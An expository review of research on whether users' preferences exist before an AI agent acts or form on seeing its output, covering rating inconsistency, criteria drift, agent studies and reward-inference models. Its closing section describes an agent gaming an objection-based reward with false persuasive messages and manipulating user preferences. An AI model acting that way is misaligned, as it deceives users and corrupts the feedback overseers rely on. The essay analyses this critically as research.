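People tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were, so a user's statement that her view changed is more informative than a statement that it didn't. "I didn't care about the initials until I saw them gone" therefore deserves more weight than "I always wanted them". The first statement could still be wrong if she is trying to be kind to whoever set up the agent. A message she wrote before the task would be better evidence than either.

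### Rating the same answer twice

Memory plays a smaller part when researchers ask the same question again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's survey answers on political issues had little relation to their earlier answers. He concluded that many had answered without having an opinion. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

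In all four histories of the folder objection, the user really wants the drafts visible by the time she complains, so none of them includes a non-attitude. But she could easily express one if the agent asked her beforehand. She might answer "Yes, keep the initials" only because the question seemed to require a decision. If the agent also offered "I have no preference" as an answer, it would be less likely to mistake a polite answer for a real preference.

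Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should check for this before they treat people's ratings as human values. They propose four tests of consistency:

- whether someone rates the same item similarly at different times;
- whether she gives similar ratings to two wordings with the same meaning;
- whether her answer depends on the order of the options;
- whether she takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value.

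They applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies. They looked at 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then sorted these cases into four types:

| Type of answer | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
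| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The question or the person's attention fails | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

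The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because their ratings conflicted, so the figure does not apply to ratings in general. In a wider set of 683 pairs of repeated or nearly identical items in PRISM, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs.

The distinction between the first two types also depends partly on definition. Ghafouri and colleagues call an inconsistent rating a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if the content raises conflicting considerations. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore largely follows from how they sorted the cases. The person who scored the greeting may have had a mild preference for friendly replies but no idea what number to give it, like Hsee's students who could not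 tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a dictionary.

The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. Across 281 comparisons of equivalent prompts, 70.8% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

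Raters with below-median inconsistency also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Developers who keep such raters, assuming that careless answers cancel out, could therefore end up with a different safety standard.

The raters who remain after filtering are not necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly everything at 100 will look consistent because she cannot go higher, so the scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way produces better models.

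Consistency tests also cannot detect a stable misunderstanding. Two raters could both pass even if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Similarly, the user and the agent could each apply "tidy" consistently every week but mean different things by it.

### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

Ratings of a greeting may be unstable because nothing depends on them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) chose a subject that people are likely to take seriously. They described two hypothetical kidney patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and the time spent waiting.

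Participants took part in up to five sessions, with up to three days between them, and made 60 choices each time. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order so that people would not recognise them. Keswani and colleagues measured stability for each repeated case as:

RS = (times the person chose her more common answer) ÷ (times she saw the case)

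If a participant saw a case ten times and chose the same patient eight times, her RS is 0.8, meaning she departed from her usual answer 20% of the time.

The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would depart from their more common answer about 34% to 38% of the time, since one patient usually wins more tosses by chance. So people were far from random even in the cases where they changed their answers most. Over 800 others passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions. If those who stayed were more conscientious, the figures understate how much people in general change their answers.

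In two of the repeated cases, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and people's answers were relatively stable. In the other four, equal numbers of features favoured each patient, and people changed their minds significantly more often. Answers were also less stable when people took more features into account. There was weak evidence that people who deliberated longer gave less stable answers, so an inconsistent answer does not necessarily mean that someone was careless.

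Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see whether people changed how they decided. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the relationship was weak. Some people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have learned what they cared about through practice, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would predict, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. Judging so many cases could also have shifted their standards, similar to criteria drift. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot distinguish a considered change of mind from an arbitrary one, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. Those reasons may be unreliable, though, because the swap studies show that people can give reasons for choices they never made.

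The kidney study is reassuring about judgments in which nearly all the considerations favor one side. If the agent had deleted the only copy of the budget, the user would probably object whether she was asked today or next week, and however the question was fairly worded, so the agent could act on a single complaint. The initials are more like the kidney cases with equal numbers of features on each side, because they help her colleagues but get in the client's way. When the agent asks about them for another folder, it should avoid reminding her what she said about this one.

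## Observations of people judging AI output

Someone checking an AI system's work usually sees a series of different items, unlike the people in repeat-rating studies, and her idea of a good one may change as she goes. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) noticed this pattern while testing software. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they introduced the term *criteria drift* for when judging outputs changes a person's standards for judging them. They point out that teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme to cover mistakes they keep finding in students' work.

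### Changing the standard while grading

Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who had built products with language models use a tool called EvalGen. For each of 100 tweets, a language model had listed up to three well-known people or other entities, with a sentence about each, and was supposed to leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble automatic checks that would separate good lists from bad ones, and they thought aloud as they worked. EvalGen suggested criteria for them to edit, had them grade some lists with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and kept the checks that best matched their grades.

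Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad list, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by marking down any list containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they accepted lists in which most of the entities were proper nouns. People can therefore relax standards as well as add them while judging outputs, and a user who has seen a dozen bare folders might stop objecting to them.

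Another participant noticed that some lists included "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and wondered whether a name from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others had both asked for a check against hashtags, but one wanted Nike left out altogether and the other wanted it listed without the symbol. Shankar and colleagues say that such mismatches can come from tacit criteria, which people hold but have not explained, or from criteria drift. A tacit criterion would be a preference the person already held, but someone who had never thought about names inside hashtags must have worked out or constructed an answer on seeing one.

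The study also found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. Two participants graded some lists before choosing any criteria, and one said this had revealed rules that were not in the model's instructions. But people still went on refining their criteria after this initial grading, and even changed earlier grades.

One participant twice gave a list a bad grade solely to stay consistent with earlier grades. The price experiments suggested that people keep later answers in line with their first, and this participant admitted to doing so. This makes drift harder to detect, because the grades look stable after the person's opinion has changed. An agent that learned from these grades would learn a standard its user no longer had.

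Nine participants are too few to support Shankar and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. The participants had also looked over the model's outputs before they started using EvalGen, which suggested most of their first criteria. Nobody had recorded what the participants wanted beforehand, so some of the "new" criteria may have been ones they already held but had not thought to mention.

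### Discovery or overfitting

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), did record what people wanted before they saw the AI's answers. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had previously had help with nutrition or maths. Each worked through three requests to an AI system, such as one for advice on losing weight. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading three AI answers and revising or adding to their criteria.

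Experts and lay people both added criteria after reading the answers. Some additions look like an existing view applied to a new case. One dietitian added "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling" after reading an answer that recommended both diets, which she considered harmful. Her criteria also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so she would probably have rejected the paleo diet if asked about it earlier, which would make her objection an implied preference.

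Two maths teachers who read the same answers about quadratic equations disagreed about the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that determines how many real solutions there are. One said an answer should not describe what the discriminant does, and the other wanted its implications included. Reading the answers may have drawn their attention to the discriminant, but they presumably disagreed because they already had different views about teaching.

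Other added criteria closely followed the answers. After one answer began by saying that a food was a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should say "right away" whether the food is ideal. The experts listed no criteria about visual formatting before they saw the answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the maths teachers 1.8. Experts' and lay people's criteria also became more alike, often because both groups asked for something that an answer had already done.

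Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this change is genuine criteria drift and how much is a response to the particular answers people saw. They compare the latter to *overfitting*, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data too closely and performs badly on new data. For example, a dietitian might ask for the verdict first after seeing one good answer that put it there. She may not care about the order in the next answer, or she may have recognised an order that has always suited her clients and that she would ask for again.

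Szymanski and colleagues also gave the task to five language models, whose later criteria mostly described what was already in the answers. So a criterion can sound sensible but do little more than describe the answer. But the study had no group that spent the second 15 minutes thinking without reading any answers. Some people might have added the same criteria anyway, because they had more time or because the researchers had asked them to refine their lists.

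In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2026), Lee and Kahng compared two ways of writing instructions for an AI moderator. Sixteen participants, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, wrote instructions for a campus forum and a restaurant review site. For one site, they used a plain editor and made up their own test comments. For the other, they used a tool that generated difficult comments, suggested reasons why a decision might be wrong and proposed changes to the instructions. Lee and Kahng did not record what participants wanted at the start.

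Participants wrote an average of 111 words with the tool and 81 in the plain editor. Nine gave concrete examples of what to allow or remove when using the tool, compared with two in the plain editor. One participant said seeing varied criticism was helpful in "setting more detailed standards".

After each task, participants labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and Lee and Kahng compared these labels with what the AI did when following the participants' instructions. The match was better with the tool, which had an average F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the plain editor. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed problems and false alarms. Lee and Kahng treat the labels as each person's intended policy. But participants chose the labels after working with the tool, which may have changed what they wanted as well as helping them express it.

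The labels could help separate these effects. About half the participants used the tool for the campus forum and half used the plain editor, but everyone labelled the same 20 campus comments. If the tool only helped people express standards they already had, the two groups should have labelled the comments similarly. With about eight people in each group, however, only a large difference would stand out from the ordinary variation between people.

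The tool's suggested reasons raise a similar problem. One participant found it hard to explain why a decision was wrong and appreciated having options to choose from. The participant may have recognized their own reason among the options or adopted a new one.

### Whether standards settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that their participants' criteria would have settled after another hour or two of grading, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs and new outputs would keep arriving. A later study, *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed evidence. Eight specialists in fields such as medicine, law and education spent 35 to 40 minutes using Attune, a tool that compares written records with one another, derives criteria from the comparisons and scores each record.

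Five of the eight participants added one or two criteria. An emergency surgeon scoring simulated casualties added "Age" after noticing that Attune accounted for blood loss but not for whether the patient was a child, for whom losing blood is more serious. A teaching assistant scoring essays added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays where these seemed to matter.

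The surgeon almost certainly knew about children and blood loss before the session, and the record was only a reminder to mention it. Chopra and colleagues could not tell recalled criteria from newly formed ones, because nobody recorded the participants' own criteria before they saw Attune's.

After their first inspection, participants rarely went back to the criteria. Their standards may have settled quickly, but they also had less to add because Attune had already drawn a fairly full list from the records. They did keep changing how the criteria affected the scores. One told Attune to give less weight to the number of relevant examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. The user with the folder might likewise always care about credit and readability but keep changing how much weight she gives each.

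Another participant said that it is easy to be harsh on the first couple of essays without a marking scheme based on the essays themselves. If so, a user who has opened only one tidied folder may judge it more harshly than she would after seeing ten.

### Complaints about commercial agents

The people in these studies were setting standards, whereas someone who delegates work to an agent mostly wants a result she can use. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who had never used agents. Each person used Operator or Manus, commercial agents that can browse the web and operate software, to do two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, or deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud for up to 20 minutes per task and then answered questions.

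Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Complaints about those errors reveal little about preferences, since everyone wants the agent to work. Other complaints concerned a mismatch with what the participant wanted or expected:

| Complaint | What may have existed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Slides about bats were mostly photographs, and the participant didn't know enough to give a talk from them | A wish for slides the participant could present |
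| Travel suggestions were too basic, as if the participant had never flown or visited another country | Travel experience that the agent did not take into account |
| Slides covered "70 to 80%" of what the participant expected, and the agent had not asked for more information | Some idea of the finished slides, and an expectation that the agent would ask questions |
| The agent did not ask how many beds the participant wanted or what the hotel room should overlook | Probably a need for one or two beds, and perhaps no preference about the view |

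The complaint about bats is the easiest to trace to something earlier, because Shome and colleagues had told participants that the slides should be ones they would be willing to present. Someone who knows little about bats could have worked out that photographs alone would not be enough, so the preference was at least implied. The complaint about the hotel room may combine two kinds of preference. A traveller usually knows how many beds she needs, but may start to care whether her window faces the pool or the plaza only when someone asks.

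Participants did not object to every surprise. One had expected to supply source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. Another was surprised that Manus had made slides in HTML, the code used for web pages, but that doesn't show the participant wanted something else. To find out whether an objection existed beforehand, researchers would therefore need to record what people wanted as well as what they expected.

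During the sessions, the interviewer sometimes asked participants what they thought would happen next. Some answers may have anticipated later complaints, and the recordings could be worth checking for this. But in their findings, Shome and colleagues do not compare any complaint with an expectation recorded before the agent started. The participant who put the slides at "70 to 80%" of expectations did so after seeing them, when the expectations could already have changed.

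Another participant said that something obvious to a person may not be obvious to an AI, so "you don't think to tell it and then realize there's a gap". This closely fits the case of a user who already held a preference but never stated it. However, the participant is recalling an earlier state of mind, so the remark needs the same caution as the folder user's claim that she always wanted the drafts kept.

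Observing people at work is a good way to find objections that few experimenters would think to test, such as a complaint about too many pictures of bats. The participants also chose their own topics and destinations, so they had more reason to care about the results than people choosing between strangers' faces. But without an earlier record or a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether seeing the result created an objection or only gave the person a reason to voice it.

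### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could combine the written criteria from the dietitians' study with random assignment. They could ask dietitians to list what they want from an AI answer about a breakfast cereal, then ask a random half whether the answer should begin with its verdict or its reasons, varying which option the question mentions first. The other half would not get this question, because it could itself create a preference.

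For the next 15 minutes, the researchers randomly divide everyone into three groups:

- one group keeps working on its criteria without seeing any answers;
- one group reads three answers that begin with the verdict;
- one group reads the same three answers, rearranged so that the verdict comes last.

Everyone then chooses between two versions of a new answer that differ only in where the verdict appears. They also say what they had wanted at the start.

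A dietitian who listed "verdict first" at the outset already held that preference. If the group that read no answers adds it as often as the group that read verdict-first answers, extra time is probably enough to bring it out. An implied preference would be missing from the first list but would not depend on the order of the question or on which answers people read.

A constructed preference would differ between the two reading groups. Comparing each with the group that read nothing would show whether one set of answers or both had changed people's preferences. The researchers could also check for misremembered preferences by comparing what people say they wanted at the start with their replies to the direct question.

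Such a study would estimate how often each kind of preference occurs, though it could not classify every objection. It would need to be much larger than the observational studies. If 50% of one reading group and 30% of the other chose the verdict-first version, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would require about 270 dietitians. Researchers could more easily recruit people who want help planning a holiday, and vary whether the plans they read begin with the total cost.

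## Models of users: inferring preferences that may not exist yet

An agent with an hour to tidy a user's folder has to guess what she wants from the evidence it has, because it can't run a randomised experiment on her first. Computer scientists usually treat this as inferring a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. They assume the function is fixed but hidden, and that what the person says or does is noisy evidence of it.

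The agent starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it as evidence comes in:

P(R | e) ∝ P(e | R) · P(R)

R is a reward function and e is a piece of evidence. P(R) is the agent's probability for R before seeing e, and P(e | R) is how likely e would be if R were correct. P(R | e), the *posterior*, is the agent's probability for R after seeing e.

Suppose the agent assigns a 30% probability to the user wanting names visible in the folder. It then finds a comment in the slide deck asking someone to credit a colleague. It estimates that 60% of people who want names visible would have written such a comment, compared with 20% of everyone else. The updated probability that the user wants names visible is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%.

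But if the user will construct her preference only on opening the folder, the agent is estimating something that has no value yet.

### What a room or a folder reveals

According to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a robot that enters a place where people have been living can infer some of their preferences from how they have left it, without being told. If a busy room contains an intact vase, its owner probably dislikes breaking vases, since otherwise the vase would probably have been broken by now. The robot can infer that it should avoid the vase. The paper's algorithm compares possible reward functions by how likely each would have been to produce the present state.

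Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, explain that this algorithm had to simulate every past that could have led to the present, which was feasible only in tiny grid-based worlds. Their version learns to work backwards from what it observes. In a physics simulator, it could reproduce a skill from a single moment of an expert's performance.

It is harder to infer preferences from the folder than from the room, because old drafts survive if nobody does anything, while a vase survives in a busy room because people take care. Someone typed the initials into the file names, so they probably served a purpose once, perhaps to avoid overwriting a colleague's work, which no longer matters when the proposal is finished. The folder also can only reflect preferences that people have already acted on.

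### Preferences and irrationality

To learn from behaviour, an agent must also assume something about how people act on what they want. A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they usually pick the better option and make mistakes at random. But a user who puts off tidying every day for three months keeps making the same mistake, and an agent that assumes mistakes are random would conclude that she likes the mess.

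Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot solve this problem. They call a full description of what a person would do in every situation her *policy*, π. A *planner*, p, stands for all her reasoning and biases, and turns her reward function into that policy:

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the same policy whatever the reward. The user's behaviour towards her folder therefore fits all of these explanations:

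- she wants the drafts where they are and acts accordingly;
- she wants them gone and always does the opposite of what she wants;
- she wants nothing in particular and leaves them there by habit.

Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the agent knows her policy perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation would not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that crude explanations like these are about as simple as any can be, while a realistic account of human biases is more complicated. This part of their argument is less formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations.

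They conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. This is less discouraging than it sounds because, as they point out, people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. For example, most people would say that a user who keeps complaining about her folder but never tidies it is procrastinating.

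But the proof assumes that the person has a reward function. A user who objects to losing the initials may have fixed preferences and a planner that exaggerates losses, or her preferences may have changed when she opened the folder. Her behaviour could be identical in both cases, but the agent has a reason to leave the bare folder alone if her planner exaggerates losses, and a reason to restore the drafts if her preferences changed.

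### When the hidden quantity can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers a way to describe the second case. It replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The AI system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same event can get different scores at different times. The user might have given the merge +3 when she wrote "tidy" and −2 when she opened the folder, and neither score would be a wrong estimate of the other.

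A 50% chance that a user wants visible initials can therefore describe two different populations. In one population of 100 users, 50 already want the initials and 50 don't, while in another, nobody has a settled view. Suppose an agent asks half of each population "Would you miss the initials?" and the other half "Would one clean file be easier, even without the initials?" In the settled population, about half of the users asked either question want the initials kept. In the unsettled one, perhaps 90% of those asked the first question do, and 10% of those asked the second.

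The average is 50% in both populations, so an agent that kept only this figure could not tell them apart. A user's answer in the settled population reflects a preference that will probably still be there next month, while an answer in the unsettled population mostly reflects which question the agent asked. An agent that updates as if R were fixed will become equally confident in both cases and may apply the answer to every later folder. To avoid this, it would need to represent how much an answer depends on the question, as well as which answer is likely.

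Developers have started to test agents with users whose preferences are incomplete. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between users and agents, distinguishes preferences that the agent can learn by asking from "triggered" preferences, which form only when the agent brings up relevant information.

### CoPref: users who learn what they want

Saracay and colleagues, whose sweater study showed people stating preferences after seeing examples, built the most detailed model of such a user, called CoPref (short for co-constructed preferences). In one of their examples, a new hiker asks for boots by size, price and colour. She can't state a preference for lug depth, the depth of the tread, because she has never heard of it. But it affects where she can safely walk, and she may care about it once someone explains it.

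In the model, F is the set of features that could matter and x\* is the item that would suit the user best. Her preferred value for each feature is whatever value x\* has. Her *preference state*, Sₜ, is the set of features on which she has formed a view by turn t of the conversation. It can grow but never shrink:

Sₜ ⊆ Sₜ₊₁ ⊆ F

The agent enlarges this set by what it says. Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from information economics between features that people can judge before buying, after some experience, or only with expert knowledge:

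| Type of feature | What the user needs before she has a view | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Price or size | Ask a question, show examples or explain |
| Experience | To see real options | Whether a film builds slowly | Show examples |
| Credence | Knowledge she lacks | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain |

A user who doesn't know what lyocell is can't usefully answer a question about it. If the agent explains the fabric, lyocell becomes part of her preference state, and she can use it to guide the search and judge the results.

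The sweater study supports the idea that people need different kinds of help. Of the 25 participants, 44% asked for both examples and explanations at some point, and the other 56% asked for only one. Gender was the only one of the ten features that everyone treated as the same type. Saracay and colleagues recruited the participants by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30.

The study also treated "I don't care" inconsistently, counting it as a settled preference if a participant said it at the start but as a failure to form one if she said it after seeing examples. A person who looks at six necklines and realises that she doesn't mind has learned something an agent should know, so the 85% and 75% success rates may understate how often the help worked. They may also overstate it, since some participants may have named a neckline only because the form had a box for it.

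### CoShop: agents that stop teaching too soon

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, which tests shopping agents on 300 simulated users looking for clothes, films or books. They based each simulated user on a real person's records, and the target x\* was the last item that person had bought or rated highly. At the start, the simulated user knew slightly too little to identify the target.

The agent had up to five conversation turns, in which it could ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searched the catalogue and recommended five items, and the user picked one. A language model played the user but could draw only on the user's current preference state. The agent succeeded if the user picked the target.

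When claude-sonnet-4.6 received all of a user's preferences at the outset, it succeeded 94.3% of the time. When it had to converse with a CoPref user, it succeeded 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any domain:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
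| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

These models came out in 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are probably out of date. On films and books, the best model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small, older model. It typically used all five turns and led its users to form views on more features than any other model did. gpt-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. No model offered technical explanations without being asked, so none unlocked any credence features.

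When Saracay and colleagues replaced gpt-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving agents the user's past ratings did not help, even though those ratings had shaped which features the user could discuss.

The drop from 94.3% to 27.6% depends partly on how the benchmark classifies features. It compares a person's past purchases with the catalogue and treats values that are rare in the catalogue as credence features. As a result, none of the simulated readers could say which author they wanted until the agent gave an explanation, although real readers often name authors. But this classification can't explain the whole drop. When users could answer a question about any feature, gpt-5.2 still succeeded only 57.0% of the time, so agents also failed to find out things that users could have told them.

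A more basic limitation is that the target, x\*, is fixed. Two agents that bring up the same features in a different order and with different examples produce exactly the same user. CoPref therefore models how people discover preferences (what Fourati and colleagues would call revealed and refined targets) more than how they construct them.

Saracay and colleagues say real users would be harder to work with, because they might need several explanations or change their minds. But CoShop's fixed target makes the test stricter in one way. Someone who came to like shallow-tread boots because she saw a good pair first might be happy with several of the five recommendations, but only one would count as correct in CoShop.

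Path dependence would be easy to add to the model, for instance by letting the first example shift the user's preferred value, but the benchmark would then have no fixed correct answer to score against. If the conversation partly determines which boots the user wants, an agent could score well by steering her towards boots that are easy to find.

### Instructions, choices and conversations

Real users bring their own evidence, and an agent has to decide how much to trust each kind. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past choices predicted people slightly better than written instructions did. An agent with no information about the person already got 65% right, so the choices added only nine percentage points and the instructions six. The results also varied with the type of question:

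| Type of question | Agent with past choices | Agent with written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with one lottery clearly better | 99% | 95% |
| Designed to reveal inconsistent choices | 70% | 66% |
| Hard, with lotteries close in value | 69% | 66% |

Agents were nearly always right when one option was clearly better and wrong about a third of the time otherwise. People's repeated choices between kidney patients showed a similar pattern, which suggests that some of the agents' errors came from people having no firm preference. But Ellis and Huang never gave people the same pair twice, so nobody knows how well the participants' own earlier choices would have predicted their later ones.

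Some questions tested whether people followed *expected utility theory*, which says they weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. For example, people chose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. The second pair only divides the probabilities by four, so the theory predicts the same choice in both, but many people switch. For each such inconsistency, the agent with instructions matched 4.1 percentage points fewer of a person's choices, and the agent with past choices matched 2.6 points fewer. Among people with no inconsistencies, the two agents did about equally well.

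Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent people may have more complicated preferences that are hard to put into words but show up in their choices. That fits the larger drop for written instructions, though people without settled preferences would also be harder to predict from either their instructions or their choices.

Ellis and Huang also gave agents both kinds of evidence and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. So if a user writes "tidy" but has always kept her drafts, whether the agent keeps them may depend on which model she uses.

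Another approach is to help people reflect before they answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what it means for a simulated farm worker to pick apples "respectfully" among its neighbours. Participants commented on a few examples, and a language model, gpt-3.5, suggested which features they seemed to be using and which others they might consider. After replying, they labelled 50 scenes as respectful or not, and the system predicted some of these labels from the conversation. Its accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a driverless car, and the reflective system averaged 65%, compared with 53% for the other.

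Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate what they value. It also changed what some participants valued. Five participants in the farm study said they reconsidered their definition of respect after seeing the system's alternatives, and seven of the 21 revised their comments on the examples.

As with Lee and Kahng's moderation tool, the participants chose their labels after the dialogue, which may have changed their standards. If the system suggests that picking up rubbish might be respectful and a participant agrees, the system will predict her labels better than a comparison system that never saw the suggestion, even if she had never thought about rubbish before. Researchers could test for this by randomly varying which features the system suggests to each participant and checking whether the labels follow the suggestions. The method used only a handful of examples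 per person and a model that is now several generations old, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what current systems could achieve.

Agents can also infer a preference that the request does not state. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol shop in a simulated store. The request named two preferences without ranking them, such as a lighter laptop and longer battery life. One laptop was best on both, but the agent stopped within the first three of 88 pages and never found it, so it had to trade one preference off against the other. When the request mentioned one preference first, the agent bought the best item it had seen on that preference in 45 of 50 runs. When the order was reversed, it favoured the other preference in 41 of 50. The agent said that the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first.

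Word order is some evidence of what a user cares about, because people sometimes put the important thing first, but the agent turned this weak hint into a firm priority. A user who asks for "a tidy folder where everyone gets credit" could receive a bare folder, while one who asks for "credit for everyone and a tidy folder" keeps the initials. Either might object that she never made that trade-off, and she would be right, because the agent constructed the preference.

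### What she wants now and what she will say later

Even a perfect model of the user would leave the agent with a choice, because it could aim for what she wants when it acts or for what she will say when she sees the result. These can conflict. In the following invented example, the user has answered several fair questions about folders, and the agent also knows how similar users have reacted:

| | Bare folder | Folder with initials |
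|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is what she wants now | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that she objects on opening it | 55% | 20% |
| Chance that she still objects two weeks later | 10% | 25% |

She probably wants the bare folder, because the client comes first. But she will notice the missing initials when she opens it, while a folder that looks much as before would give her little to react to. An agent that aims for her present wishes or looks two weeks ahead will merge the drafts, but one that aims to avoid an immediate objection will leave them as they are.

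The agent could combine her present wishes with her first reaction. Let w be the weight on what she wants now:

Bare folder: 0.80w + 0.45(1 − w)

Folder with initials: 0.20w + 0.80(1 − w)

The two are equal when w is about 0.37, so the agent should merge the drafts if it gives her present wishes more weight than that. More data about her would make the percentages more precise but would not determine w, which depends on which of her judgments should count.

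How much weight her later judgment deserves should depend on why she would object. If opening the folder teaches her something, such as that the client expects to see who wrote each draft, her later judgment is better informed and should count for more. If the loss is just more noticeable at first, her answers to several fair questions are probably a better guide. A preview might bring the two judgments closer, since she could react before the agent acts.

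Developers already choose which moment's preferences a system favours, often without saying so. According to an analysis summarised in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), methods that learn from demonstrations favour a person's earlier preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback favours her judgment after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages her immediately.

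### Agents that change what people accept

An agent that developers reward for avoiding objections can improve its score without improving its work. Suppose it delivers the same bare folder but adds the message "Clients always prefer a folder like this", and the chance of an objection falls from 55% to 30%. The agent's score rises from 45% to 70%, even if the message is false. Nobody has to design the agent to persuade, because training can favour any message that tends to be followed by fewer complaints. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* similarly concludes that existing alignment methods can systematically reward questionable influence when people's preferences can change.

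Some influence is welcome. If the agent truthfully explains that the client opened the wrong budget last month, the user may stop objecting for a good reason. But she may also stop objecting if the explanation is false, and we can't tell these cases apart by counting objections. The count also doesn't show whether a user has got used to tidy folders or has gradually stopped caring whether her colleagues get credit.

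Armstrong and Mindermann define manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. This definition works if the user has a stable reward function, but it is little help when the agent's influence determines which preferences the user ends up with.

One strict safeguard would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the user might have. Kanwal and Tran think this would often leave the agent doing nothing. In the folder example, the agent could never tidy the user's files, because she might dislike any change to them.

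Kanwal and Tran propose instead to let agents influence people within limits. They would constrain an agent in five ways:

- it should not set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term values;
- she should still endorse what happened when she looks back;
- it should not change her preferences too much or too fast;
- it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate;
- when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

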